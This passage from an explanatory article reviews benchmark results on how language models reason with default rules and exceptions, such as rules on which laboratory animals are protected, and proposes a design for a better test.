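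They tested 28 models, all now old. Claude 3 Opus did best, scoring 96.5% across 15 uncontroversial patterns that included these two. Results on the Nixon diamond varied more. Claude models mostly declined to draw a conclusion, as a skeptical reasoner would, while scores in the GPT-4 family ranged from worse than guessing to 100%.

Asking these models to think step by step often made them less accurate. Among those that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. Prompting an older model to explain itself is different from training a model to reason at length, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the result for Qwen3-32B. In some explanations, the models confused exceptions with counter-examples. After being told that one hummingbird, Frank, doesn't drink nectar, Gemini 1.5 Flash treated Frank as contradicting the rule and declined to infer that another hummingbird,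 Henry, does.

### Newer models

The models tested in DERELAB are no longer the strongest, so its results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in September 2026 on 1,440 problems in a formal logic of arguments with defaults and preferences. A problem counted as solved only if every part of the answer was correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% at its highest reasoning effort and 61.5% at low effort. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%. The study did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

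In one task, a model must give the status of several claims at once, which is similar to identifying which of a laboratory's animals are protected. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 89.7% of the partial credit on that task but got every status right in only 34.2% of problems. Someone who spot-checked a few animals could easily miss an error elsewhere in the list.

Training on such problems can help a model solve new ones without improving its results on other tests. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on newly generated problems and raised its score on unseen ones from 20.4% to 53.3%. Its accuracy on DEFREASING stayed at about 70%. On Belief-R, another test of revising conclusions, the model almost never did so when new evidence called for it, before or after the training.

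A model may also overlook the rule it needs when the rule book is long, including an exception that protects or exempts an animal. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tested models with 200 rules. GPT-5.5 scored 38.8 out of 100 on questions about which rule takes priority and 60.7 on special cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.4 and 51.7.

Results can also change without notice. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews. Applicants need flight experience and a licence unless they are over 60. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. It got the other seven wrong in all ten runs of each, so taking the majority answer would not have helped.

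By April, the model answered most of those seven correctly, although its version name hadn't changed. A laboratory that had tested the model in March would have had no warning of the change, and a later change could make the model worse. One attempt to fix the errors by rewriting the instructions reduced the number of wrongly rejected applicants from seven to four, but the model then wrongly accepted 20 others.

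Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that is deploying a formal rule engine as an alternative, so they have a commercial interest in showing such failures. They do report that one model, GPT-5.4, got every spacecraft case right, and they acknowledge that their engine guarantees only that it applies the rules as written. If a language model or a person encodes the law wrongly, the engine will apply the mistake every time.

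### A test for hierarchies of moral status

None of these tests concerns moral status. DERELAB's hierarchies give each class only one parent, so no animal in them can be both a rabbit and a food animal, as Bramble is. Its default chains include disagreements between two experts, but the model is told which expert is more reliable. Each hierarchy also passes down only one property, so the test can't show whether a model that removes one protection also drops another.

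A better test could use the cases from the earlier sections. Suppose the model starts with the rat example and the rules about rabbits and food animals, all as defaults, and the instructions tell it to prefer more specific rules and to draw no conclusion from an unresolved conflict. The correct answers would then be:

| Animal | Added information | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pip | She was bred for research | Not inspected; still protected from cruelty |
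| Pip | A register also lists her as a mammal | No change |
| Pip | Her laboratory has volunteered, and volunteers' rats are normally inspected | Inspected again |
| Bramble | She lives on a meat farm | No conclusion on inspection; still protected from cruelty |
| Rat in the corridor | None | Inspected; no conclusion on whether she was bred for research |
| Wild-caught rat | Research-bred mice are normally not inspected | No change |

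The instructions have to specify the policy because the formal methods disagree about some of these cases. Otherwise, a model that leaned towards protection, and so protected Bramble, would lose marks for a reasonable choice. A formal reasoner could compute a separate answer key for each policy.

Each problem should come in two versions with the same structure, one about animals and protection and one in invented words. Sadhu and colleagues found that using real names instead of invented ones made little consistent difference, except in branching trees, where all seven models they compared did better with real names. But their real names included "concert guitar" and "mandolin", which few people have moral views about, whereas a model's training data contains a great deal of argument about animals. If a model correctly exempts "research-bred zibbers" but not research-bred dogs, its answers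 depend on something other than the rules.

The scoring should separate protections that the model wrongly removes from those it wrongly adds, since two models with the same accuracy could make opposite mistakes. It should also check all the other conclusions after each change. When a model proposes an exception, *DeFAb* (2026) similarly checks whether the edited rules lose conclusions they should have kept. A test that checked only whether an exception is valid would be too easy. *ABD* (2026) had eleven frontier models write exception rules and reports that the stronger ones soon reach the ceiling on that measure.

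Staff could run each problem several times, with the facts in a different order and with the question reversed, so that "Must Pip be inspected?" becomes "Is Pip exempt?". Pip's status is the same in every version, so a model that gives the same yes or no answer to both questions would get one wrong. The laboratory would have to repeat the test regularly on the model it uses, because the provider may change the model without changing its name.
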